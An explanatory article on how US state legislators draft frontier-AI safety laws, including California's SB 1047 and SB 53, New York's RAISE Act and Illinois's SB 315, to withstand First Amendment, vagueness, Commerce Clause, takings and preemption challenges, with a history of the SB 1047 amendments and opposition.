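# Drafting AI safety laws to survive constitutional review

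## What courts test and what a bill's drafter can change

Several American states regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Congress has passed no comparable statute. The state laws differ in detail but generally require a large developer to write down how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, publish or file certain documents, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

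A company that thinks a state AI safety law violates the United States Constitution can ask a federal court to stop the state from enforcing it. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has sued two states over their AI laws, California in December 2025 and Colorado in April 2026. Legislators who write AI safety bills therefore draft them expecting a suit. The court decides which legal test to apply, but its choice depends largely on features of the text that legislators control: whether the law makes a company say something or do something, whether the required statement is a fact or an opinion, and whether the public reads it or only a regulator. A drafting device, as used here, is a choice of wording or structure meant to ensure that a law faces an easier test, or that the court strikes down less of it if the state loses.

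### The laws

Most of the argument concerns six measures. "SB" stands for Senate Bill and "AB" for Assembly Bill.

- SB 1047 (California, 2024) would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
- SB 24-205 (Colorado, 2024) regulated "high-risk" AI systems. The state repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.
- AB 2013 (California, 2024) requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. It has been in force since January 1, 2026, and xAI's challenge is on appeal.
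- SB 53 (California, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. It has been in force since January 1, 2026.
- The RAISE Act (New York, 2025) imposes requirements similar to SB 53's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) adds a yearly independent audit. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the framework and audit duties following a year later.

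The Illinois legislature modeled its bill on the New York and California laws, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. Law firms disagree about how well the three fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a national standard in practice, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes "an emerging patchwork". Whether the laws conflict could matter in court, because a conflict between state rules is one argument for striking a law down.

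Litigation leaves the status of two items on the list uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that Colorado's replacement statute, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless xAI's pending suit delays it. In the California case, xAI argued its appeal on November 18, 2026 before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

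### How a company challenges a state law

A company challenging a statute sues the official who would enforce it, usually the state's attorney general. xAI filed its suit over AB 2013 on December 29, 2025, three days before the act took effect. In a pre-enforcement challenge like this one, the company sues without first breaking the law and paying a penalty. Goodwin (2026) reports that xAI asked for a declaration that the act violates the Constitution and a permanent injunction against the attorney general. It did not ask for money. The Eleventh Amendment generally shields states from damages claims in federal court, so a challenger can realistically win only an order governing future enforcement.

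Such a case can last for years, and the company usually asks at the start for a preliminary injunction, which blocks the law while the case continues. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, the company has to show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor the order. In speech cases the decision depends mostly on the likelihood of winning, because irreparable harm is easy to show. For example, in *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), a Second Circuit case about labels on light bulbs, the trial judge found irreparable harm both because the manufacturers could never recover their compliance costs from the state and because the statute forced them to speak. A developer could make both arguments against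 almost any AI disclosure law.

In a preliminary ruling, a court predicts which side will probably win, and the final decision can differ. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit found that parts of two California climate-disclosure laws likely violate the First Amendment. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the ruling decides only whether the state may enforce those parts during the suit, and the trial court has yet to rule on the merits. A state's early win is also provisional. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

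For a legislature, though, the early stage of a lawsuit may matter most. The Ninth Circuit put California's climate-risk reporting law, SB 261, on hold in November 2025, and it remains on hold a year later. If a court did the same to a frontier AI law, developers could train and release several generations of models before anyone knew whether the law was valid.

What a court tests also depends on whether the challenge is facial or as-applied. *Facial v. As-Applied Challenges* (Idleman, 2023) describes a facial challenge as a claim that the law is unconstitutional as written, without reference to the challenger's own facts. In an as-applied challenge, the company argues only that the state may not enforce the law against it in its circumstances. If a statute required a summary of training data, a facial challenger would argue that the state may not demand such summaries from anyone. An as-applied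 challenger might concede that most summaries are harmless but object that its own would reveal a particular secret.

A facial challenge can strike down a whole law, but it is harder to win than an as-applied challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that even in a free-speech case, the challenger must show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. This gives drafters a reason to write statutes in which most of the duties are clearly constitutional.

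### The three tests for compelled speech

The most common objection to disclosure laws is that they compel speech. The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, so a law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech. Courts apply one of three tests, depending on what kind of speech the law compels.

Courts by default apply strict scrutiny to a law that tells a speaker what to say, because such a law is "content-based". The government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling state interest. Narrow tailoring means, roughly, that no less intrusive measure would serve that interest. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) observe in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny.

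Commercial speech gets less protection. *Assessing Commercial Disclosure Requirements under the First Amendment* (Brannon 2019) sets out two definitions the Supreme Court has used: a narrow one, speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction, and a looser one, expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience. Advertising clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a company's report on the dangers of its own research does. For truthful commercial speech about a lawful activity, courts apply intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson*, a 1980 decision about a utility's advertising. The government must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it and be no more extensive than necessary.

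Zauderer review, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the most lenient test. It applies to commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. The state only has to show that the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws reviewed under this test survive.

A law may also avoid all three if it regulates conduct and burdens speech only incidentally. A court may then apply the rational basis test, under which the law need only be a rational way to address the problem. States seldom lose under this test. Brannon cautions, however, that conduct can be hard to tell apart from speech and that the Supreme Court has not often used this reasoning to save a law from a First Amendment challenge.

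The light-bulb case shows that the choice of test can decide whether a law survives. In 1998 Vermont passed a statute requiring manufacturers to label certain products that contain mercury, including fluorescent lamps. The label had to tell buyers that the lamp contained mercury and that they should recycle it or dispose of it as hazardous waste. A trade association sued. The trial judge in effect applied the *Central Hudson* test, asking whether the requirement went further than the state's purpose demanded. The judge decided that it was "far more extensive than is necessary" and blocked the law for lamps. On appeal the Second Circuit held that this was the wrong test. The manufacturers had conceded that the label was commercial speech, and its content was factually accurate, so the requirement only had to be reasonably related to the state's goal. The appeals court lifted the injunction.

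The test does not settle every case. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit reviewed an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers disclose economic information about particular products. The panel classed the disclosures as commercial speech but left open whether *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer* governed, because the law survived the stricter of the two. A well-supported statute can therefore survive some doubt about the standard. But the disclosures first had to qualify as commercial speech, and that is the requirement frontier AI laws are most at risk of failing.

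Courts also disagree about how far *Zauderer* reaches. Some judges apply it to factual disclosures that serve a range of public purposes, such as keeping mercury out of the environment, which was the aim of Vermont's label. Others would confine it to its original setting, in which the state corrects misleading advertising. Judge Bernal leaned that way in the AB 2013 case and applied *Central Hudson* instead. Yet the Ninth Circuit used *Zauderer* review in April 2026, in *Fresenius Med. Care Orange County, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), where the state's interest was in preventing deception. It found that a requirement to give patients factual information about their health coverage options passed the test. The panel still struck down the requirement because it held that the statute's unconstitutional provisions could not be severed from it. The choice of test may also depend on the circuit. New York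 is in the Second Circuit, so the state could defend the RAISE Act with the light-bulb precedent, which California can cite only as persuasive authority.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgments, to connect each disclosure to a product and how the company develops or uses it, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. Following this advice improves a state's chances of lenient review but cannot guarantee it while courts still disagree about what lenient review covers.

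### The other grounds of attack

Challengers rarely rely on free-speech claims alone. The business groups that sued over California's climate laws pleaded compelled speech, preemption and dormant Commerce Clause claims, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). Baker Botts counts four constitutional theories in xAI's complaint against Colorado.

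Courts infer the dormant Commerce Clause, a limit on state laws, from Congress's power over interstate commerce. A law that discriminates against out-of-state business almost always fails, while an even-handed one fails only if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The lamp makers also argued that Vermont's statute violated this limit because they would have to label every lamp they sold nationwide. They lost because the statute did not regulate lamps sold elsewhere and no other state had a conflicting rule.

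A law is void for vagueness under due process if an ordinary reader cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it as they please. Words such as "reasonable" and "unsafe" are open to this objection, though many valid laws contain them.

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment requires a state to justify treating people differently, and the justification must be much stronger when the state does so by race or sex. In April 2026, the U.S. Justice Department relied on the clause to argue that the algorithmic discrimination rules in Colorado's SB 24-205 imposed race- and sex-conscious obligations, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. Frontier safety laws are less exposed because they sort companies by computing power and revenue. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers an equal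 protection claim unlikely even against outright limits on releasing a model.

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. A trade secret loses its value once it is public, so a company can argue that forced publication is a taking. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that xAI made this claim alongside its speech claim against AB 2013.

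A preemption challenge rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause rather than on a claim about rights. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, whether Congress says so expressly or a court infers it. For state AI laws, this risk lies mostly in the future. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft federal bill in September that would override them.

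The table pairs each ground for a challenge with the device that drafters use against it. Limits on enforcement and severability clauses help the state against a challenge on any ground.

| Ground of attack | Drafting device meant to answer it |
|---|---|
| Compelled speech: the law regulates speech, not conduct | Write the duty as something to do, such as testing a model or hiring an independent auditor |
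| Compelled speech: the law demands opinions on contested matters | Require facts about the product or about the developer's existing practices |
| Compelled speech: the law forces publication | Send sensitive material to a regulator in confidence |
| Dormant Commerce Clause | Tie duties to activity in the state and treat local and outside companies alike |
| Vagueness | Define key terms and set numerical thresholds |
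| Equal protection | Sort companies by computing power or revenue, and avoid duties that turn on race or sex |
| Taking of trade secrets | Allow redactions and add a public-records exemption |
| Preemption | Add a savings clause that gives way to federal law |
| Any ground, in a suit before enforcement | Limit who may enforce the law |
| Any ground that defeats only part of the law | Add a severability clause |

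## The constitutional case made against SB 1047 in 2024

SB 1047 drew opposition from technology companies, investors, trade associations and some academics, but few of them argued that the bill was unconstitutional. One trade association explicitly objected on First Amendment grounds, arguing that code is speech and that the bill restrained it in advance. Opponents also raised compelled speech, vagueness and the bill's reach beyond California, but mostly as practical complaints without a constitutional claim.

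State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, kept amending it, so each objection applied to a particular version. The March version required developers to decide before training a model whether they could make a "positive safety determination", and to certify it under penalty of perjury (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). In June the Assembly removed the provision that had replaced this one. In August the legislature replaced the remaining perjury certification with an ordinary statement of compliance. According to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, the final bill barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

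### Code, weights and prior restraint

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, made the clearest constitutional argument against SB 1047. Its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, called the bill a form of "unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech". A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, and courts presume it is invalid. The page quotes wording that the Assembly struck in June 2024, so it addressed a version of the bill from that spring.

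Other critics applied the argument to model weights, the numerical parameters that determine what a model outputs. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an essay published in June 2024, sets out their theory in order to rebut it. Together, the two versions of the argument run as follows:

1. Computer code is speech that the First Amendment protects.
2. Model weights are a kind of code, so publishing them is also speech.
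3. A law that forbids publication until the developer meets the state's safety conditions is a prior restraint.
4. SB 1047 contained such a prohibition, so a court should presume it invalid.

The Chamber of Progress supported the first step with two Supreme Court cases, *Reno v. ACLU* and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. These cases are weak support because neither decided whether programming language is speech. *Reno* concerned indecent material on the internet, and *Brown* concerned the sale of violent video games to minors. Other critics relied on the *Bernstein* litigation of the 1990s, which is more relevant because it concerned the source code of an encryption program.

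The third step is also open to doubt. Prior restraints typically require an official's permission before publication or forbid publication by court order. SB 1047 had no licensing step. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the attorney general could have sued those who judged badly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote in June that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI".

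The complaint about the "creation" of code fit the early text better than the final one. The March version prohibited developers from starting training while an unreasonable risk remained. The final bill still required precautions before training, including a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down, but its prohibition applied to use and release.

A second free-speech theory held that a model's outputs are protected speech. On this view, a state that forbids a model's release because the model could easily produce instructions for a bioweapon is restricting speech because of its content, which would usually trigger strict scrutiny. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, may have had similar concerns when he called the bill "probably illegal" in *The Dispatch*. In a passage that the Chamber of Progress quoted, he asked legislators to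 tailor their solutions precisely to clearly defined problems, which resembles the narrow tailoring that strict scrutiny requires.

### Lawfare's reply: models as tools for expression

The Lawfare essay's writers disagreed among themselves about whether SB 1047 was good policy. They agreed that the First Amendment criticism was "quite weak".

They accept that some code is expression but deny the second step, that publishing model weights is speech. An automated training process, not a person, produces the weights, and no person can read them. They note that leading researchers needed months and a lot of computing power to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. Weights therefore fail the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, which requires that someone intend to convey a particular message and that the audience be likely to understand it.

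The Lawfare essay gives a similar answer on outputs. A narrative video game conveys something its creator wants to tell the player, whereas a general-purpose model can produce text on almost any subject, including claims that neither its developer nor its user knows or believes. The essay's example is ChatGPT describing the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing. ChatGPT might also name Paul as the best Beatle when everyone at OpenAI disagrees. According to the essay, such systems are better understood as tools for composing or transmitting human expression, or for non-expressive purposes such as designing proteins.

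Tools for expression still get some protection. The writers concede that a court would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government. But they argue that protection for tools is weaker than protection for speech itself, and that SB 1047 would survive the tests that apply:

- **Weights.** The bill restricted the release of weights because of what they enable people to do, not because of any message in them. Courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even for source code, which is far more expressive.
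- **Outputs.** A court would probably apply a version of intermediate scrutiny used for laws that burden expression incidentally. The state needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the burden on speech must be no greater than that interest requires. Courts have accepted goals as modest as preventing petty crime, so preventing mass casualties should qualify. The state need not choose the least restrictive means.
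- **Fallback.** Even if weights or outputs are partly expressive, courts allow limits on speech that is integral to crime or that materially assists foreign terrorists. The capabilities that SB 1047 targeted would almost certainly fit one of those categories.

The writers also say their defense would fail if California rejected every safety certification unread or deliberately set a standard that no developer could meet. But they argue the state could require tests in which experts try to make a model design a bioweapon, even if no developer could yet pass them and the model could not be released. They compare this to a ban on open fires during a dry year, which is valid even though protesters cannot burn effigies while it lasts.

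Part of this defense describes an earlier version of the bill, under which developers could either certify that a model lacked hazardous capabilities or adopt precautions. The Assembly removed that choice in June and applied the precautions to every covered model. The change does not affect the essay's argument about expression, but the essay's point that the bill limited open release only when a developer could not certify safety no longer applies. A defender of the final bill would have to rely on the "unreasonable risk" threshold instead.

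Opponents have at least two good answers. One is that developers express themselves through design. *AI and the First Amendment*, a panel discussion that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published in late 2025, explores this idea without mentioning SB 1047. Paul Mezzina, an appellate lawyer, compares a model to a radio station that plays the top 40 songs. The station picks its music by a simple formula, yet a court would probably object if the government ordered it to play classical music every hour. Developers could likewise claim that they shape a model to influence what it says. Another panelist, Allon Kedem, observes that developers deliberately stop models from reproducing song lyrics, which supports that claim. He also observes that developers often cannot explain why a model chose particular words, which helps the state.

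The analogy works better for some parts of a model than for others. A developer who trains a model to discuss politics in a certain way can plausibly claim to be expressing something. That claim seems weaker when a developer leaves a model able to help make a nerve agent, especially if the developer would prefer that it couldn't.

The other reply is that even if a model is a tool, its users have a right to receive information. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny only if the state's interest is unrelated to suppressing expression, and SB 1047's definitions made that harder to show. Amendments proposed in July defined one critical harm as damage from a cyberattack for which a model provided "precise instructions", and excluded harms from information that was publicly accessible elsewhere. Both changes narrowed the bill, but they made liability depend partly on the information a model conveyed.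 An opponent could argue that this regulates content and therefore calls for strict scrutiny. The defense would then depend much more on Lawfare's fallback argument about dangerous speech.

### Compelled speech, the argument opponents left mostly unmade

SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety and security protocol and to file statements about their compliance. A developer challenging these requirements as compelled speech would argue that the documents must contain more than facts, because developers have to judge which risks are reasonable and which safeguards are adequate, and people disagree about both. If so, the documents would fall outside *Zauderer* review.

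Opponents in 2024 made many of the points that the compelled-speech argument relies on. In a letter of March 11, on the bill as introduced, the Chamber of Progress (2024) said it would force developers "to engage in speculative fiction" about imagined threats. The California Chamber of Commerce called the duty to assess a model before training it a "catch-22", since a developer has to train a model before it can test it. A statement about a model that does not yet exist is a prediction, which is hard to describe as purely factual. But both groups used these points to show that the duty was unworkable. The Chamber of Progress also attacked the perjury certification on its campaign page, again objecting that compliance was impossible and prison a risk, not that the state was compelling speech.

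The Senate Judiciary Committee's answer to the catch-22 would also have helped the state in a speech case. The committee pointed out that the March text required developers to determine whether they could declare a model safe, but did not require them to declare it safe. A developer that could not do so could still train the model under safeguards, so no company had to vouch for a conclusion it rejected. Developers who took the safeguards route still had to make some statements, because they had to file an annual certification, signed by a senior officer, with details of the risks the model might pose.

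Lawfare's essay does not discuss compelled speech, and its main argument would be of little use against a compelled-speech claim. Even if model weights express nobody's views, a signed statement of compliance is made by people at the company. The state would have needed a different defense, for example that the document reports the company's own conduct or that the public never sees it.

By late 2025, opponents of state AI laws had begun to make the argument directly. a16z, which had registered opposition to SB 1047, introduced its panel by warning that courts are more likely to strike down disclosure rules that compel expression on contested topics. Mezzina cited California laws that required social media companies to report on risks to children and other companies to report on climate risk. Several of those laws were already faring badly in court.

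### Vagueness

Complaints about vague wording were much more common. On March 26, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2024), a digital civil liberties group, asked the Senate Judiciary Committee for changes. The bill counted a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" by a model as a safety incident but defined neither "sustained sequence" nor "unsafe behavior". It also covered "other threats" as severe as the listed ones without specifying who would compare them or how. EFF objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety determinations turned out to be wrong, "particularly when the goals are so hazy".

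Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the standards "overbroad, vague, and impractical" in a passage the Assembly Judiciary Committee quoted in July. The startup investor Y Combinator worried that officials could later stretch the definitions to cover existing software such as Google's search algorithm. Also in July, Fortune (2024) quoted Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, objecting to an unelected board "implementing vague safety standards on a whim".

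These complaints are easy to turn into a due process claim. "Unreasonable risk" has no settled meaning for frontier models, because the field has few agreed safety standards. Meta made that factual point in a letter to legislators, quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, when it wrote that the bill relied "on standards that do not exist". A developer therefore could not know in advance what would satisfy the law, and the attorney general could decide after the fact. The July text allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

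Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee partly agreed, calling the language "arguably overly vague" and observing that a great many of the bill's definitions relied on reasonableness, though it is a common standard in tort law. The best defense is that juries regularly apply "reasonable care" to new technologies, and an unfamiliar setting does not by itself make the standard void for vagueness.

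Amendments further weakened the vagueness claim. The phrase "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" was gone by June, though the catch-all for comparably severe harms remained in July. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty, which mattered because courts require more precision from criminal laws than from civil ones. They also replaced "reasonable assurance", an unfamiliar phrase, with "reasonable care", which has a long history in negligence cases. A facial vagueness challenge to the final bill would probably have failed, although a developer penalized in a borderline case might have had a stronger claim.

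### Activity outside California

The June text of SB 1047 defined a developer as any person who performed the initial training of a covered model, regardless of where the training took place. An opponent could have argued that the bill therefore governed a company training a model in Texas for customers in New York, and that it was invalid at least to that extent because the Constitution bars a state from controlling commerce wholly outside its borders.

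Opponents wrote in more general terms. In a letter on the March 20 text, a coalition led by CalChamber (2024) described AI safety as an issue "appropriately being addressed at the federal level" and warned of fragmented rules. The Software and Information Industry Association and its allies repeated the point about the April 30 text in a May 8 letter (SIIA, 2024). In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the bill was premature and duplicated federal efforts.

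These arguments concern which government ought to regulate. They did not amount to a preemption claim, because federal policy on frontier models in 2024 consisted largely of an executive order, voluntary commitments and guidance still in preparation. The "patchwork" complaint is closer to a dormant Commerce Clause claim, but no other state then had a frontier safety law that SB 1047 could conflict with.

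### How much of the opposition was constitutional

Very little of the case against SB 1047 rested on the Constitution. The Chamber of Progress gave constitutionality a short passage at the end of its campaign page, after startups, unclear duties and perjury. Its March letter made no constitutional claim, and neither did EFF's letter, even though EFF had backed the *Bernstein* litigation on which critics of the bill relied. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's July analysis mentions the First Amendment only in connection with employees who report misconduct. An AEI essay illustrates how unfamiliar the subject was. It describes discussions of the bill with about a dozen people in technology, only one of whom knew of the First Amendment problems with regulating AI.

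Opponents may still have thought the bill was unconstitutional. Letters to legislators are meant to win votes, and a trade association can save its legal arguments for court. The Assembly Judiciary Committee also noted that most of the bill lay outside its jurisdiction.

Most objections to SB 1047 concerned policy, not the Constitution. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that limits on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI, as CalChamber (2024) reported. The Chamber of Progress predicted that the bill would entrench the largest developers. Google argued that developers cannot foresee every misuse by third parties. NetChoice, a trade group that had just argued a major First Amendment case before the Supreme Court, joined a letter asking Newsom to veto the bill. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) makes a policy objection, that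 the bill's "fundamental problem" is regulating "model development instead of misuse".

The constitutional and policy objections overlap only on open source. If model weights are speech, a rule that deters a company from publishing them raises a constitutional question. If they are not, the harm to researchers and startups may still be a good reason to vote against the bill, but a court could not strike it down for that reason.

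Newsom's veto message of September 29, 2024 also rested on policy. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He did not invoke the First Amendment, vagueness or the Commerce Clause. He disagreed with the bill's opponents about California's authority, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted if it rested on evidence. He then convened experts to propose what he called "workable guardrails", according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

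The veto therefore gave the drafters of California's next bill no official list of constitutional defects to repair. It also meant that no court ever ruled on SB 1047. Later rulings on other laws bear on the four objections unevenly:

- **Prior restraint on code:** *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided in July 2024, helps both sides, because the Supreme Court recognized that a company's choices about what its platform shows can be protected speech, while Justice Amy Coney Barrett, as a16z's panel discussed, questioned whether that holds when an AI system simply gives users what they want.
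- **Compelled speech:** This objection is considerably stronger since November 9, 2026, when the Ninth Circuit went beyond its November 2025 order putting SB 261 on hold and found, as The Dispute Index reported, that parts of two California climate-disclosure laws likely violate the First Amendment.
- **Vagueness:** This objection is little changed, because the main rulings on California's disclosure laws have turned on what companies must say and not on how precisely the laws were worded.
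- **Activity outside California:** This objection remains weak, because the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* still allows an even-handed state law to affect business practices elsewhere.

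## From safety certification to published safety framework in California

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills, and both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Early drafts of SB 1047 let a developer certify to the state that a model was safe. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish an account of how they manage catastrophic risk, and departing from that account is a violation.

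The California Legislature removed most of the certification language before the veto. The version history of its *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists ten sets of amendments between March 20 and August 22, 2024.

### Certifying a model before training it

Under the April 8 text from the California Legislature, a developer could make a "positive safety determination" before training if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had or came close to having a hazardous capability. A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to cause a listed harm that would be significantly harder to cause without it. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and consider how others might modify the model after training.

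Developers cannot test a model before it exists, so the draft let them make the determination by comparing it with another model. They could do so if the new model would be no more capable than an existing model that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that already had a determination.

The decision determined which duties the developer had next:

- A developer that made the determination filed a certification explaining its basis with the Frontier Model Division, a new office the bill would have created in the state's Department of Technology.
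- A developer that did not make it could still train the model, but only with cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down, and a written safety protocol. It had to test the model after training and could make the determination then. If it still could not, it filed a yearly certification that it was complying with the law.

In April the penalty of perjury applied only to the certification filed before training. By June 5 it also applied to the certification filed after testing and the yearly one. But the version the California Legislature published that day was more lenient in other ways. It renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. A developer now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, and the text defined that standard as less than full or practical certainty.

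The perjury clause drew some of the harshest attacks on the bill. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, some critics claimed that developers would have to prove their models safe and could go to jail for any mistake. That overstated the risk, because perjury requires a statement the speaker knows to be false. The draft also protected a developer that made a good-faith error before training, if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had the required safeguards in place.

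The April text would also have given the state considerable control over what counted as safe. The Frontier Model Division would have issued safety standards and guidance. Any developer without a positive determination would have had to follow them, and its protocol would have had to meet any further criteria in the guidance. The Division would also have reviewed the yearly certifications, published summaries of its findings, and accredited outside firms to certify that developers followed its standards.

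### The summer amendments

The limited duty exemption was gone by the end of June, but the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division lasted until August. Statements of compliance then replaced the perjury certifications. Nathan Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still have applied to these statements. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps write it.

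Calvin wrote that the amendments abolished the Division because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The state kept a role in defining safe practice because the amendments moved the Division's three most important jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. A Board of Frontier Models, enlarged from five members to nine, would oversee that work.

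Calvin justified the switch from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" by observing that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. Brookings expected the change to reduce rigor in safety and increase legal certainty.

The August 2024 amendments also introduced the published safety document to the California bills, as a substitute for filing with a regulator. Developers would previously have had to send their full protocols and audit reports to the Division. With the Division gone, the amendments instead required them to publish redacted copies and give the attorney general the full versions on request.

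### What the enrolled SB 1047 required

The enrolled bill, the final text that both houses of the California Legislature passed and sent to the governor, required a developer to take three steps before training a model. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. A full shutdown meant halting training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The protocol had to specify procedures that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, identify a way to test for unreasonable risk, and describe when the developer would shut the model down.

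The developer had further duties before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. It had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited the use or release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

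Each year from January 1, 2026, the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor to check its compliance, and then publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It would also have had to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first statement would have been due within 30 days of the model's initial release or use.

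The statement of compliance had to assess the nature and magnitude of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause, and the risk that following the protocol would fail to prevent them. The officer signing it also had to describe how he or she had verified compliance. Developers still had to make these judgments after the perjury penalty was removed, and could have challenged the requirement as compelled opinion.

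The bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. They included the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive". A developer could follow its own protocol fully and still lose in court if the protocol was inadequate.

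### The California Report

After the veto, Newsom convened a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticized SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group released a draft report in March 2025, which CalMatters (2025) described as pushing lawmakers toward greater transparency about how companies make and operate models. It received more than 60 responses and published the final version on June 17.

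Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, take no position on any bill. They recommend an approach they call "trust but verify", in which developers disclose what they know about their models and outsiders can check it. Their recommendations include:

- public disclosure of safety practices, security practices, testing before release, sources of training data, and how people use the models
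- independent assessment of risks, with legal protection for researchers who test models
- protection for whistleblowers
- a system for reporting harmful incidents to the government
- thresholds that match the purpose of a law and that the state can revise

The case for disclosure rests partly on evidence that developers disclose too little. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The average score was 47 percent for information about risks and 31 percent for information about measures to reduce them.

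Bommasani and colleagues also cite ExxonMobil, whose researchers modeled global warming with considerable accuracy while the company publicly described climate projections as uncertain. They use the example to argue that the public should not have to depend on what a company chooses to reveal, and that disclosures need independent checks. They do not accuse AI companies of similar motives.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge in one short paragraph that disclosure requirements may raise a First Amendment concern by compelling speech. They discuss it alongside other possible objections to transparency, such as privacy, security and trade secrets. Using the language of *Zauderer* review, they advise that courts are more likely to uphold a requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" instead of "highly subjective", and if the duty is not "unduly burdensome".

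The paragraph does not apply that advice to the report's own recommendations, some of which would be hard to satisfy with facts alone. For example, Bommasani and colleagues favor more transparency about safety cases, the arguments a developer uses to justify its decisions about a model's safety. A developer can report as fact that it made such an argument, but the argument contains judgments that others may dispute.

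### What SB 53 requires

Three weeks after the final report, Wiener announced amendments that added safety disclosures to SB 53. Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, welcomed the amendments, which it said put the working group's recommendations into law.

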